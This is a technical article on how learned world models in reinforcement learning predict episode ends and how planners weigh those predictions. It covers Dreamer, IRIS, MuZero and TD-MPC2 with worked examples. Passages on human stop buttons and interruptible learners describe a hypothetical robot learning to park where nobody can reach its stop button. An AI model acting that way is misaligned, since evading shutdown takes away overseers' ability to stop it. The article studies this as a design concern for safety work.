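# Learned predictors of episode ends in model-based reinforcement learning, and whether planners avoid the ends they predict

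## Episodes, values and agents that plan with a learned model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and the designer decides what earns it, such as scoring a point or walking a metre without falling. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will lead to. It can then compare possible actions before taking one, or practise on predictions alone. Some of these learned models also predict whether the current run will continue or end. For example, a walking robot's model may predict that a long step will end the run in a fall. Whether the agent then avoids the long step depends on how it counts reward, especially what it counts after the run ends.

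### States, rewards and values

At every step the agent is in some state (the position of the pieces on a board, the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a reward and the next state. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. Often the agent observes only part of the state, for instance through a camera, and has to work from an internal summary of its observations so far. The same definitions then apply with that summary in place of the state.

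A good policy aims for a high return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

G₀ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 followed by nothing give 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A reward of 1 at every step forever gives 10.

Murphy's book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives two reasons for using a discount factor. It keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction has no end, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it lies 15 steps away and 0.84 if it lies 17 steps away. Murphy also points out that discounting by γ amounts to assuming that the interaction stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, so the formula contains an assumption about endings even before a model has learned to predict them. At γ = 0.95, the chance of stopping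 is one in twenty per step, which gives an average of about twenty steps, or two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second.

The value function V(s) is the average return from state s when the agent follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return when the agent takes action a first and then follows its policy. Q is more convenient for choosing actions, because the agent can compute it for each available action and take the one with the largest value. Murphy illustrates Q with a corridor of three squares, one above the other, and an exit at either end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible moves afterwards, the value of moving down is 1 from the lowest square, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top one. The value of moving up from the top square is 0, because that move ends the episode without a reward.

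The agent has to learn these values from experience. It could play each run to the end, add up the rewards and average over many runs, but this is slow and the totals vary widely between runs. Many methods instead use bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards the agent has yet to observe with the estimated value of the next state. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, they compute the target r + γV(s′) and move V(s) part of the way towards it. For example, if V(s) = 5, r = 1, V(s′) = 6 and γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, and a learner that closes half the gap moves V(s) to 5.7.

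The drawback is that the learner updates its estimates from other estimates, so whatever value it assigns at the end of a run gradually affects the estimates for earlier steps. In Murphy's corridor example, the learner starts with every value at zero. The first run sets the value of moving down from the lowest square to 1, the second raises the middle square to 0.9, and the third raises the top square to 0.81. A wrong value at the exit would have spread up the corridor in the same way.

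### Episodes and their ends

An episode is one run of an agent's interaction with its environment, from a start state to a cutoff, which is any event that ends the run. A termination is a cutoff that the learner treats as a real end, after which it counts no further reward. A truncation is a cutoff from outside the task, such as a time limit, after which the learner still counts the reward it estimates would have followed.

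The terminal value is the value assigned to everything after a termination, and it is usually zero. Theorists get the same effect by sending the agent into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives a reward of 0. In both cases, the bootstrapped target r + γV(s′) reduces to r.

Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe Gymnasium, a widely used software interface between learning agents and their test environments, and point out that its predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two kinds of cutoff. In Gymnasium, a termination depends on the state the agent has reached, typically success or failure at the task, while a truncation depends on elapsed time. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the fastest strategy may be to cross the line at a speed that would wreck the car a moment later, because the episode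 ends before the crash. If the finish is a truncation, the agent does best to drive as though the race continued, giving up some time on the last lap to stay on the road. The track and the car are the same in both cases, so the best behaviour changes only because the designer labelled the finish differently.

### World models

A world model is a learned model that predicts what follows from an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to an early control system by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In reinforcement learning, the term still has a fairly narrow meaning: the model takes a state and an action and outputs the next state and the reward. Elsewhere it has a broader meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai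 AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes from state to state, and this definition does not include reward. The narrow meaning is the one that matters for agents that choose actions by their predicted return.

Given a predicted state and another action, the model predicts the next state and reward. Repeating this step produces an imagined rollout, which is a sequence of simulated experience. Many models predict compact internal codes instead of images, which takes little compute. If the model also predicts termination, it can generate whole episodes without the real environment, as *DreamTest* (2026) explains. The continuation predictor is the part of the model that outputs the probability that the episode continues.

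*Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the world model, a descriptive part that approximates how states change under actions, from the planner, a normative part that picks actions to meet an objective. Different planners can run on the same model. If an agent steers away from an ending that its model predicts, the explanation therefore has to include both the prediction and how good or bad that ending is under the planner's objective.

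### Searching at the moment of choice

The most direct use of a world model is to search it whenever the agent has to act. A planner in this sense compares predicted futures from the current state and returns the action that starts the best one. It rarely looks all the way to the end of the episode. A common score for a candidate future adds up the predicted rewards over n steps and then bootstraps, with a value estimate standing in for the rest:

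r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)

After one real step the planner throws the remainder of the plan away and starts afresh from wherever the agent now is.

Checking every possible future is feasible only in tiny problems, because the number of futures grows exponentially with the depth of the search. When the actions are few and distinct, as in board games, planners usually use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many continuations from the current state. At each step, the search chooses an action, favouring those that have scored well so far, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried, and draws the next state from the model. When it reaches a state new to the tree, it estimates that state's value and averages the estimate into the scores of the actions that led there. MuZero, which plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, runs this search entirely inside a learned model, and it trains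 that model only to predict the rewards, values and good moves that the search uses.

Robots have continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, and their planners tend to work by sampling action sequences. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of sequences from a probability distribution, runs each through the world model, shifts the distribution towards the few that score best, and draws again. This can take a lot of computation. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports 9,000 world-model rollouts per decision for its strongest competitor and 9 for its own method, which trains a network to improve the plan.

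Two planners with the same perfect model and the same rewards can choose different moves. Murphy gives an example with two moves. Going down first guarantees a total reward of 20. Going up first leads to one of two states with equal probability. In each state, one second move yields 30 and the other yields nothing, but the better move differs between the states. A planner that has to fix both moves in advance values going up at only 15, so it goes down. A planner that accounts for the agent observing its state before the second move values going up at 30, so it goes up.

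### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The alternative is to use the world model to generate training data. The agent produces many imagined rollouts, and an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy on them as if they were real. Textbooks call this background planning, although the trained agent does no planning when it acts, because its policy maps the current state directly to an action.

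The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer family. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents the third version, which consists of three networks. The world model predicts the outcomes of actions, the critic estimates the value of each outcome, and the actor, or policy, learns to choose actions that lead to the most valuable outcomes. Generating imagined experience takes little computation. The second version could simulate 2,500 trajectories in parallel on a single graphics processor, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020).

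For the fourth version, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, improved the policy purely inside the model, without any contact with the real environment. The policy learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Imagined rollouts can be shorter than that because the critic estimates the rewards that would follow the last imagined state. The discount factor is 0.997, which on Murphy's reading corresponds to an interaction of about 330 steps.

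There is no sharp line between decision-time search and training in imagination. MuZero, for instance, uses a learned policy to propose moves and a search to refine them. But the two differ in when a predicted cutoff has its effect. A planner uses the prediction when it compares actions, so changing the prediction, or the value that the score assigns to ending, may change the very next action. In a policy trained on imagined rollouts, predicted cutoffs have their effect during training, by shaping how the policy tends to act in certain states, and changing those tendencies takes more training.

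### The question, and why the cause of the cutoff matters

If a world model predicts that only some of the available actions lead to a cutoff, will the agent avoid those actions?

Ideally, a planner would avoid a fall that it predicts. A robot on the ground collects no more reward for walking, and it could have prevented the fall by acting differently. A lost game is similar, but it usually carries its own penalty, so the agent may have reason to avoid the losing move whatever value it assigns to the time afterwards. In both cases the end of the episode is part of the task itself, and avoiding it is part of doing the task well.

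A time limit, by contrast, arrives at step 1,000 whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action over another. The experimenter sets it more for convenience than because of anything in the task. If the learner counts it as a termination, it underestimates the value of the states just before the limit, and bootstrapping spreads the error to earlier states.

The hard case is a person who presses stop. The interruption comes from outside the task, like a time limit, but it may well depend on what the agent does, like a fall. People tend to stop machines that are doing something they dislike, and the agent may have actions that make the press less likely or keep it from taking effect. The designer would usually want the prediction not to push the agent towards or away from being stopped. Work on safely interruptible learners tries to make that goal precise. Despite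 interruptions, these learners still learn the behaviour that would be best if none were to come. Gymnasium's two definitions do not settle how to classify a press, which is neither a success or failure at the task nor a time limit, so someone has to decide how to record it. If the training data mark every cutoff with the same flag, a continuation predictor that learns from the flag outputs only a probability of stopping, without the reason.

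The prediction may also be wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a planner as an adversarial user of its own model, because a search for high predicted return also finds the places where the model is too optimistic about return. If the model fails to predict a cutoff, it can overestimate the return of a plan that runs through that cutoff, and the search can pick the plan because of this error.

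## How agents learn to predict that an episode will end

Without a continuation predictor, a world model's imagined rollouts continue past the point where the episode would end. If a walking robot falls at step 5 of a 15-step rollout, the model still generates states and rewards for steps 6 to 15, which the real robot would never reach. *Maximum Entropy Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a termination classifier to Dreamer so that the agent does not optimise reward in states beyond the end of the episode. According to Zidan and colleagues, many world models now include predictors for reward or continuation, because an agent has to tell whether an imagined future is desirable and whether it is over.

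### Input, target and loss

The predictor is a small network attached to a much larger model. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, describes the same design as the 2023 preprint.

At every step, DreamerV3's world model keeps a running summary h of the episode so far, including the latest action, and a compact code z for the current observation. These two sets of numbers make up the latent state, which is the only input to the predictor of episode ends. Anything missing from the latent state, such as the time on the experimenter's clock, cannot affect the prediction.

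The agent saves every step it takes in the real environment in a replay buffer, along with a flag c that is 1 if the episode continued and 0 if it terminated. This flag is the predictor's training target. The environment's software sets it, so what counts as an end depends on the designer's choices. In the Minecraft experiments of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, an episode lasts until the player dies or 36,000 steps have passed. The original environment also ended the episode when the player broke diamond ore, often before the player could pick up the diamond and earn the reward. The researchers removed that rule. Had they kept it, the predictor would have learned to expect an end when the player broke diamond ore.

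The loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. If ĉ is the predicted probability that the episode continues, then

loss = −[c ln ĉ + (1 − c) ln(1 − ĉ)]

Suppose ĉ = 0.99. The loss is 0.01 if the episode continues and 4.6 if it ends, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. The average loss is lowest when ĉ matches the true frequency. If episodes continue from a given kind of state 90% of the time, the best output for that kind of state is 0.9.

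DreamerV3 minimises this loss jointly with the losses for images, rewards and predicted states, so training on episode ends also changes the networks that compute the latent state. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes the same framework but groups the continuation and reward losses in one term and puts image reconstruction in another, which is convenient for newer designs that no longer reconstruct images.

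During imagination there is no stored flag, so the predictor supplies a value of c for each predicted latent state. DreamerV3 then computes the return of the rollout backwards from its last step:

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁]

Here v is the critic's value estimate, and λ (0.95 in DreamerV3) sets the relative weight of the rest of the rollout and the critic's estimate. The flag c multiplies everything after the current reward, so the formula gives an ordinary bootstrapped return when c = 1 and only rₜ when c = 0.

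### How the designs differ

DreamerV2, introduced in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, predicts a discount factor rather than a separate flag for whether the episode continues. The target is 0.999 at steps within an episode (the paper's list of settings gives 0.995) and 0 at terminal steps. The ideal output is therefore 0.999 times the probability of continuing, or about 0.4995 for a state that ends the episode half the time. In DreamerV3, the predictor learns only whether the episode continues, and the discount factor γ is fixed at 0.997, so a designer can change how far ahead the agent looks without changing what the predictor has to learn.

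DreamerV2 runs its imagined rollouts for the full 15 steps, even if the model predicts that the episode will end earlier. When training the actor and critic, it weights each step by the product of the discounts predicted up to that step. States after an end that the model predicts with near certainty therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

IRIS, an agent that Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret built for Atari games (*Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, 2022), stops a rollout when it predicts that the episode has ended. It turns each frame into a short list of symbols and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The same transformer is trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict whether the episode ends. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, it had learned that an episode of Breakout ends when the player misses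 the ball, and that an episode of Gopher ends when an enemy reaches the carrots the player has to protect.

The two approaches have the same effect on average. If the probability of an end at some step is 0.3, IRIS stops about 30 of every 100 rollouts there, while DreamerV2 continues all 100 and cuts the weight of the later steps to about 70%. They differ more in their inputs. DreamerV3 predicts the flag from a latent state that already includes the observation at that step, while IRIS predicts it from the frames so far and the action just chosen, without the resulting frame.

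Agents that plan as they choose each action have been slower to add predictors of episode ends. MuZero has none. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) introduced TD-MPC, a planner that looks a few steps ahead in a latent model and then bootstraps from a learned value estimate. In *TD-MPC2*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) tested its successor on 104 continuous control tasks, but the agent did not support tasks with terminations until April 2025. That support is off by default to keep results reproducible across releases, so the planner treats every episode as continuing unless the user turns it on.

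The main text on Dreamer 4, a newer agent, does not make clear whether the model learns to predict episode ends. Hafner and colleagues keep c in the return formula, where it marks non-terminal states, but the output networks they describe predict actions, rewards and values, and the main text gives no loss for predicting c. If nothing in the model predicts ends, c stays at 1 throughout every imagined rollout, and a death in Minecraft affects the imagined return only through the rewards and values that the model predicts after it.

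*Horizon Imagination* (2026) moves the prediction of episode ends out of the main model. A large network generates future observations, and a separate lightweight network predicts reward and termination from them. The reasoning is that an environment's physics carries over between tasks, whereas rewards and endings are specific to one task. Designers could train the large network once and train a new small one for each task. For example, the large network could predict that a robot will lie down, while the small network predicts whether lying down ends the episode.

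In *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, Kim (2026) uses one classifier to predict both the sign of the reward and whether the episode ends. The three signs (−1, 0 or 1) and two termination outcomes combine into six categories.

In text environments, a model can predict the end of an episode as part of the next observation. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the text that will follow each action. If the predicted text reports that the task is complete, the action gets a value of 1. If it reports that the episode ended without success, the action gets a value of 0. Otherwise, the critic estimates the value. This works in ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, and lets the model predict how an episode ends as well as whether it ends, which a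 single flag cannot express. It does not work in the household tasks of ALFWorld, because their observations do not report the end of an episode.

### From one step to a whole episode

A continuation predictor gives one probability per step. To find out how likely an episode is to last, one has to combine them. *DreamTest* shows how. It uses a world model to guess which starting conditions will make a trained agent fail, so that testers can spend their simulator time on those. Its predictor outputs the probability d that the episode ends at a given step, and the probability of surviving through step t is the product

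Sₜ = (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₜ)

The probability that an episode ends at exactly step t is Sₜ₋₁ × dₜ, the probability that it survives the earlier steps times the probability that it then ends. Suppose dₜ is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 over three steps. Survival falls to 0.9, then 0.72, then 0.36, and the probabilities of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.36. The remaining 0.36 is the probability that the episode outlasts the rollout, and DreamTest adds it to the last step.

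DreamTest uses a second network to predict whether an end at each step would be a failure, because the end flag is the same whether a parking episode ends with the car in its slot or against another vehicle. If the predicted failure probabilities in the example are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the overall failure score is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.72 × 0.9, or about 0.76. On three benchmarks (parking, a simulated humanoid and a self-driving car), these scores identified failing conditions better than the best earlier method, by 97%, 12% and 39% on a standard measure for rare events. Imagined endings can therefore be informative about actual ones, at least when the agent under test is fixed and the model has the agent's full training log.

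The predicted chance of surviving a rollout is the product of the survival chances at each step, so small errors build up. If a predictor gives perfectly safe states a 1% chance of ending, predicted survival drops to 86% over a 15-step rollout, which might be tolerable, and to 5% over the 300 steps of DreamTest's humanoid task.

### Ends are rare in the data

An episode of 1,000 steps contains at most one terminal flag. A predictor that gives every step a 0.999 probability of continuing has learned nothing about when episodes end, but its average loss is only about 0.008 per step. By comparison, DreamerV3 stops minimizing two of its other losses once they fall below 1. Training therefore does little to make the model predict terminal steps correctly, even though that is the predictor's purpose.

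Sampling can make episode ends even rarer in the training data. Dreamer agents train on short sequences cut from stored episodes, and if every possible 50-step sequence is equally likely, only 1 in 951 sequences from a 1,000-step episode includes the last step. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* avoids this by picking a starting point anywhere in the episode and moving it back if fewer than 50 steps remain. About 1 sequence in 20 then includes the end. Because each sequence has 50 steps, terminal flags still make up only 1 in 1,000 training examples, the same proportion as in the episode itself.

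Other designs give rare events more weight. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) found that which outcome is rare changes during training. Early on, the agent seldom wins, and at other stages it seldom loses, so the model has few failures to learn from. The paper therefore groups episodes by total reward and weights each group by the inverse square root of its frequency, so an outcome that is a hundred times rarer gets ten times the weight per episode.

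Giving ends extra weight in the loss makes the predictor overestimate their probability. If the real chance of an end is 0.1% per step and the loss counts every end 100 times, the output that minimizes the loss is about 9%. Over 15 steps, that would lower the predicted chance of survival from 98.5% to 24%.

*WMPO* (2025), which trains robot policies on imagined video, has a related classifier that recognises success. Each training batch has equal numbers of positive and negative clips, so the classifier's raw output also overstates how likely the rare event is. WMPO compares this output with a threshold chosen on separate validation data, which can correct for the imbalance, instead of using it as a probability. A Dreamer-style agent has no such step because it multiplies the predicted probabilities directly into the return.

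The examples also go out of date as the agent learns. In the parking data for *DreamTest*, 132 of 5,099 episodes (2.6%) were failures. When the researchers reran 4,547 of the starting conditions with the final agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 passes became failures. The cars and the parking lot were the same, but the agent had learned to drive better. A predictor that looks at individual states is less affected than one that looks only at starting conditions, because a collision ends the episode under any policy. It still needs data from the states that the current policy visits. Gao and colleagues keep updating their world model during training because an improving policy reaches new states and tries new actions.

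### Predicting an end from predicted states

When DreamerV3's predictor is trained on a stored episode, the latent state for the last step includes an encoding of the last observation. If that observation shows a robot on the floor, the predictor only has to recognise that the robot has fallen, which is much easier than predicting a fall. The predictor loses this advantage in imagination, where latent states are generated without observations.

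An imagined rollout has no last observation, so the continuation predictor can detect a robot's fall only if the world model first predicts a latent state that represents the fallen robot. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot stays upright, the predictor outputs a probability near 1. That output is correct for the state it received, but the rollout continues past the point where the robot should have fallen. A continuation predictor can therefore be accurate on stored data and still miss many ends in imagined rollouts. IRIS avoids part of this problem because its predictor never receives the resulting frame, in training or afterwards. However, once the rollout is under way, the earlier frames it relies on are also generated.

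Uncertainty about whether an episode will end can enter when the model predicts the next state or when the predictor judges whether that state is an end. If a long step makes the robot fall 30% of the time, about 30 of 100 imagined rollouts of that step should contain a fallen robot, because Dreamer draws each imagined state at random from the predicted possibilities. The predictor can then be confident in every rollout. If the episode instead ends because someone presses a remote switch, and nothing in the last image shows it, no latent state indicates the end. If the switch stops the robot once in 500 steps on average, the best the predictor can do is output a 0.998 probability of continuing for every state.

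*DreamTest* adds two losses to narrow the gap between training and imagination. One compares the latent state that the model predicts without the current observation to the state it infers with that observation. The other makes the same comparison several steps ahead, which trains the model to continue from its own predictions. DreamerV3 uses a version of the one-step comparison.

Errors still accumulate when a model runs on its own output for many steps. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a robot planner that received one real observation and then planned from its own predicted states for up to 100 control steps. The planner succeeded in 23% of episodes with 5-step rollouts and in 36% with 30-step rollouts. Giving the 5-step planner a real observation after every step raised its success rate only to 30%, so drift in the predicted states explains part of the failures.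 Any such drift also affects an end predictor that takes those states as input.

The latent state can also omit a detail needed to predict the end of an episode. DreamerV2 did poorly at Video Pinball, and *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* suggests that this is because the ball fills only a single pixel. The model learns its latent state mostly by reconstructing images, and leaving out one pixel hardly affects the reconstruction loss. If that explanation is right, such a model would also struggle to predict when the ball is about to be lost. A model could similarly omit a small warning light on a robot, or a hand at the edge of the image.

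### What the predictor can learn about causes

Because the flag records no reasons, a continuation predictor learns only which situations tend to come before an end.

Suppose a delivery robot's battery fails in 1% of steps, wherever the robot is, and in the kitchen a cook also presses its stop button in about 9% of steps. A well-trained predictor puts the probability that the episode continues at 0.99 in the corridor and about 0.90 in the kitchen. Both numbers are right, but you can't tell from them that the extra risk in the kitchen comes from a person's decision. If the camera shows the cook, the predictor can do better by lowering its output only when the cook is there. It may rely on the cook's white apron to do this, if every cook in the data wore one.

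DreamTest and WMPO overcome this limit by giving their models another label. DreamTest records whether an end was a failure, and WMPO counts the final clip of a successful attempt as a positive example and clips from a failed attempt as negatives. A designer who wants a model to distinguish battery faults from button presses would also have to record which was which, as some experiments with human interventions do.

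A predictor can learn fairly complicated warning signs even without a label for the cause of an episode's end. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models an outside observer who stops the agent after too many undesirable actions. The learner assigns a cost to each state and action, adds up the costs over a recent window, and converts the sum into a probability of being stopped. It can therefore learn that three slightly reckless turns in a row are more likely to get the agent stopped than one. The training data are imbalanced here too, because a stopped run supplies one positive example, while a run of H steps without a stop supplies H negative ones. The learner ends up with a description of the behaviour that precedes a stop, which may not match the observer's reasons.

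That distinction matters when the agent could interfere with the cause. Suppose the delivery robot can park against the wall so that nobody can reach its button. If it has parked that way many times, the stored flags show that episodes rarely end in that position, and the predictor learns this without representing the button. If it has never parked that way, the predictor has no data on the position, and its output depends on which familiar situations the position resembles.

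The same applies to a kind of halt that has never happened. If people walked past the robot a thousand times and nobody pressed the button, the flag was 1 every time, and training pushed the predicted probability that the episode continues towards 1 when a person is near. That prediction is correct given the data, but the predictor would also make it the first time someone reached for the button, unless reaching for it looked like something that had ended an episode before.

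World models built from a language model may be an exception, because they have already learned from a great deal of human text. In one test by Gao and colleagues, an agent sampled four possible actions for a household task in ALFWorld, and a world model predicted what would follow each. Choosing by those predictions succeeded 66.4% of the time with a trained world model and 61.7% with the same language model before any training on the environment, compared with 56.9% for a majority vote among the actions. The untrained model could apparently make some useful predictions about a household environment it had not been trained on. The test did not cover endings, which ALFWorld's observations do not report. But human text also contains many descriptions of people switching machines off, so a model of this kind might predict a halt that appears nowhere in the agent's own experience.

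## How a predicted end changes the score of a plan

A predicted end affects what an agent does only if the continuation probability is part of the score a planner uses to compare actions, or part of the return used to train a policy.

### The score of one step

Suppose an action earns a reward r, and the model predicts that the episode then continues with probability c. If it continues, the agent reaches a state worth V′. If it ends, everything afterwards counts as the terminal value T. The score is the reward plus the discounted average of the two outcomes:

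score = r + γ[cV′ + (1 − c)T]

The reward is outside the brackets, so it counts in full even if the step ends the episode. When c = 1, the formula is the usual bootstrapped target, and when c = 0, it is r + γT.

To see what the agent gains from a safer action, hold everything else fixed and raise c a little. The score then changes at the rate

slope = γ(V′ − T)

If continuing is worth more than ending (V′ > T), a higher c raises the score, and the planner favours actions that keep the episode going. If the two are worth the same, c drops out of the score, so even an accurate prediction has no effect. If ending is worth more, the planner favours actions that make an end likelier. The formula has no separate penalty for ending. Most agents set T to zero by convention, so the slope of the score with respect to c is γV′, and the agent avoids ending the episode only to the extent that it expects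 reward from the rest of it.

By the same algebra, a step with continuation probability c scores γ(1 − c)(V′ − T) lower than a step that is sure to continue.

### A gate on the direct route

A robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it runs, and γ = 0.9, so running forever is worth 10. At a fork, it can take a direct route or a detour. On the direct route, it earns 1 for this step but passes a gate that ends the episode half the time, so c = 0.5. On the detour, it earns nothing for this step but always gets past the gate, so c = 1. Once past the gate, the robot runs forever, and T = 0.

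Direct route: 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 5.5

Detour: 0 + 0.9 × 1 × 10 = 9

The planner takes the detour. Without a continuation predictor, it would treat c as 1 everywhere, score the direct route at 10 and take that route to the gate.

The direct route scores 1 + 9c, which exceeds the detour's 9 only when c is above 8/9. The planner goes through a gate that ends 5% of episodes, because the direct route then scores 9.55, and avoids one that ends 15%, because the score drops to 8.65. If the predictor outputs 0.95 when the true probability is 0.85, the robot goes through the gate and scores 0.35 less on average than it would on the detour.

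The threshold depends heavily on the discount factor. DreamerV3 uses γ = 0.997, and so does MuZero on Atari games. At that value, running forever is worth about 333, and the threshold rises from 8/9 to 0.997, so a predicted risk of 0.3% is enough to make the robot take the detour. Risks this small are hard for a neural network to estimate accurately. If a predictor wrongly gives a harmless gate a 1% chance of ending the episode, the direct route looks 3.3 points worse than it is, while the detour lowers the score by only 1 point. A far-sighted agent may therefore take detours to avoid ends that would never have happened.

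### Several steps, and the two places where Dreamer uses c

Over a longer plan the continuation probabilities multiply. Write cₖ for the probability that the episode continues after step k. With T = 0, the score of a plan of n steps is

r₀ + γc₀r₁ + γ²c₀c₁r₂ + … + γⁿc₀c₁…cₙ₋₁V(sₙ)

The planner weights each reward by the chance that the episode lasts long enough for the agent to collect it. If the gate is one step further on, the robot's next three continuation probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 1. Only the last two rewards are halved, so the direct route scores 1 + 0.9 + 0.405 + 3.645 = 5.95.

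In DreamerV3's return, c also multiplies everything after the current reward. But the agent does not compare routes at the fork, so the prediction has to shape its policy during training. Suppose the policy still takes each route half the time and the critic has learned the average return, 7.25. An imagined rollout through the gate returns 5.5, which is 1.75 below the critic's estimate, and one along the detour returns 9, which is 1.75 above it. The update makes the policy less likely to choose the gate and more likely to choose the detour, and over many updates the policy learns to take the detour.

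The strength of that push depends on the other rollouts. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, DreamerV3 divides these differences by the spread of returns whenever that spread is larger than 1. The spread is measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile and smoothed over time. If it is 7, the difference of 1.75 becomes 0.25. If it is 100 because the agent gets far more reward elsewhere, the difference becomes 0.0175. The detour is still the better action, but the policy learns more slowly to take it.

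A predicted end can also take time to affect a plan's score fully, because the continuation predictor may predict the end before the critic's estimates reflect it. DreamerV3's return combines the two at every step, so a loss at one step is multiplied by γλ, or about 0.947, for each step back. Ten steps earlier, 58% of the loss remains, compared with 97% under discounting alone. The score includes the rest once the critic has learned lower values for the states leading to the end.

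*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* describes how DreamerV2 also weights imagined steps by these probabilities in its training losses. This effect is easy to confuse with the one on the return. A low c in the return lowers the score of the action before the gate, while a low c in the weights makes the policy learn about half as much from the steps behind the gate. Without c in the return, the weights alone would not keep the robot away from the gate, because the direct route would again return 10 and the detour 9.

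For tasks with continuous actions, DreamerV2 trains its policy by backpropagating the gradient of the return through the world model to the action. When the model predicts ends, c is a factor in that return, so the return's slope with respect to c, γ(V′ − T), becomes part of the training signal. If leaning back slightly makes a fall less likely, the gradient points towards leaning back, even if no imagined rollout includes that action.

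### Planners that score sampled action sequences

TD-MPC2 compares action sequences sampled from a bell-shaped distribution, much as the cross-entropy method does. In the original version, by Hansen and colleagues, the score is the sum of discounted rewards up to the horizon plus a learned value for what comes after it. This score does not include c. *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), a paper on robot control with learned world models, gives the TD-MPC score in the same form.

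If the learned values account for ends but the planning score leaves out c, looking further ahead can make a planner choose a route it would otherwise avoid. At the fork, a well-trained value estimate for the direct route is 5.5, and a planner that relies on it takes the detour. A planner that looks one step further adds the reward of 1 to the discounted value of the state behind the gate. Every run that reached that state went on undisturbed, so its value is 10. The direct route therefore scores 1 + 9 = 10, and the planner chooses the gate.

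*Hierarchical World Models as Visual Whole-Body Humanoid Controllers* (2024) presents Puppeteer, an agent made of two TD-MPC2 models. One issues movement commands, and the other carries them out with a simulated humanoid's 56 joints. An episode ends when any part of the body except the feet touches the floor, or after 500 steps. The researchers added a network that predicts the probability of an end from the latent state and the action. They cut the value targets at real ends during training, and note that the planner must also cut its rollouts and value estimates.

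The planner relies on predicted ends, which are noisy. Puppeteer gradually lowers the weight of later rewards and values as the predicted risk builds up, so a small error in the predictor causes a small error in the score. At the gate, predictions of 49% and 51% give the direct route scores of about 5.59 and 5.41. If the planner instead cut every rollout where the predicted chance of an end was above one half, the same predictions would give scores of 10 and 1. According to the paper, the weight cannot fall below zero. A product of probabilities would not need that limit, so the program may subtract the risks one after another. The two methods give similar weights when the risks are small. Three steps with a 10% risk each leave a weight of 0.73 by multiplication and 0.70 by subtraction.

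It is harder to tell how much the prediction helped. The researchers gave the ordinary TD-MPC2 agent the same ability to handle ends, and they report that it learned highly unrealistic movements when they removed the rule about touching the floor. The rule clearly mattered, but removing it takes the ends out of the value targets as well as the planning score. The paper's main ablations vary the training data and the use of planning, but not how the planner cuts its rollouts. Predicting falls also didn't keep the humanoids on their feet for long. On a hurdles course, episodes averaged 71 steps with TD-MPC2 and 101 with Puppeteer, although these averages include early training, when falls are most common.

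### MuZero, which searches past the end

MuZero has no continuation predictor, and its search can continue past the end of a game. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, searched with a simulator that contained the rules. When the search reached a final position, it used the actual result of the game and went no further along that line. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the simulator with a learned model and gave final positions no special treatment. MuZero's search can therefore add a move after checkmate and score the resulting position with the same value network it uses for other positions.

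For this to work, the network has to give sensible values to positions that cannot occur. Training therefore treats a terminal state as absorbing, which means that whatever the agent does next, it stays there and the value does not change. In the formula, MuZero learns T as the value of another state, so it needs no separate c for an end that is certain. In a board game, T is the result. A win is worth 1, which no continuation can beat, so the search favours moves that end the game in a win. Once an Atari game is over, no more points can be scored, so T is 0.

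Uncertain ends are harder to handle because MuZero's model predicts a single next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left random transitions to later work. At the gate, the model cannot predict an open gate half the time and a shut one the other half. Training can still push the value of the one predicted state towards the average of the observed outcomes, 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The direct route then scores 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, as before, and the planner takes the detour even though no part of the model outputs the probability of an end.

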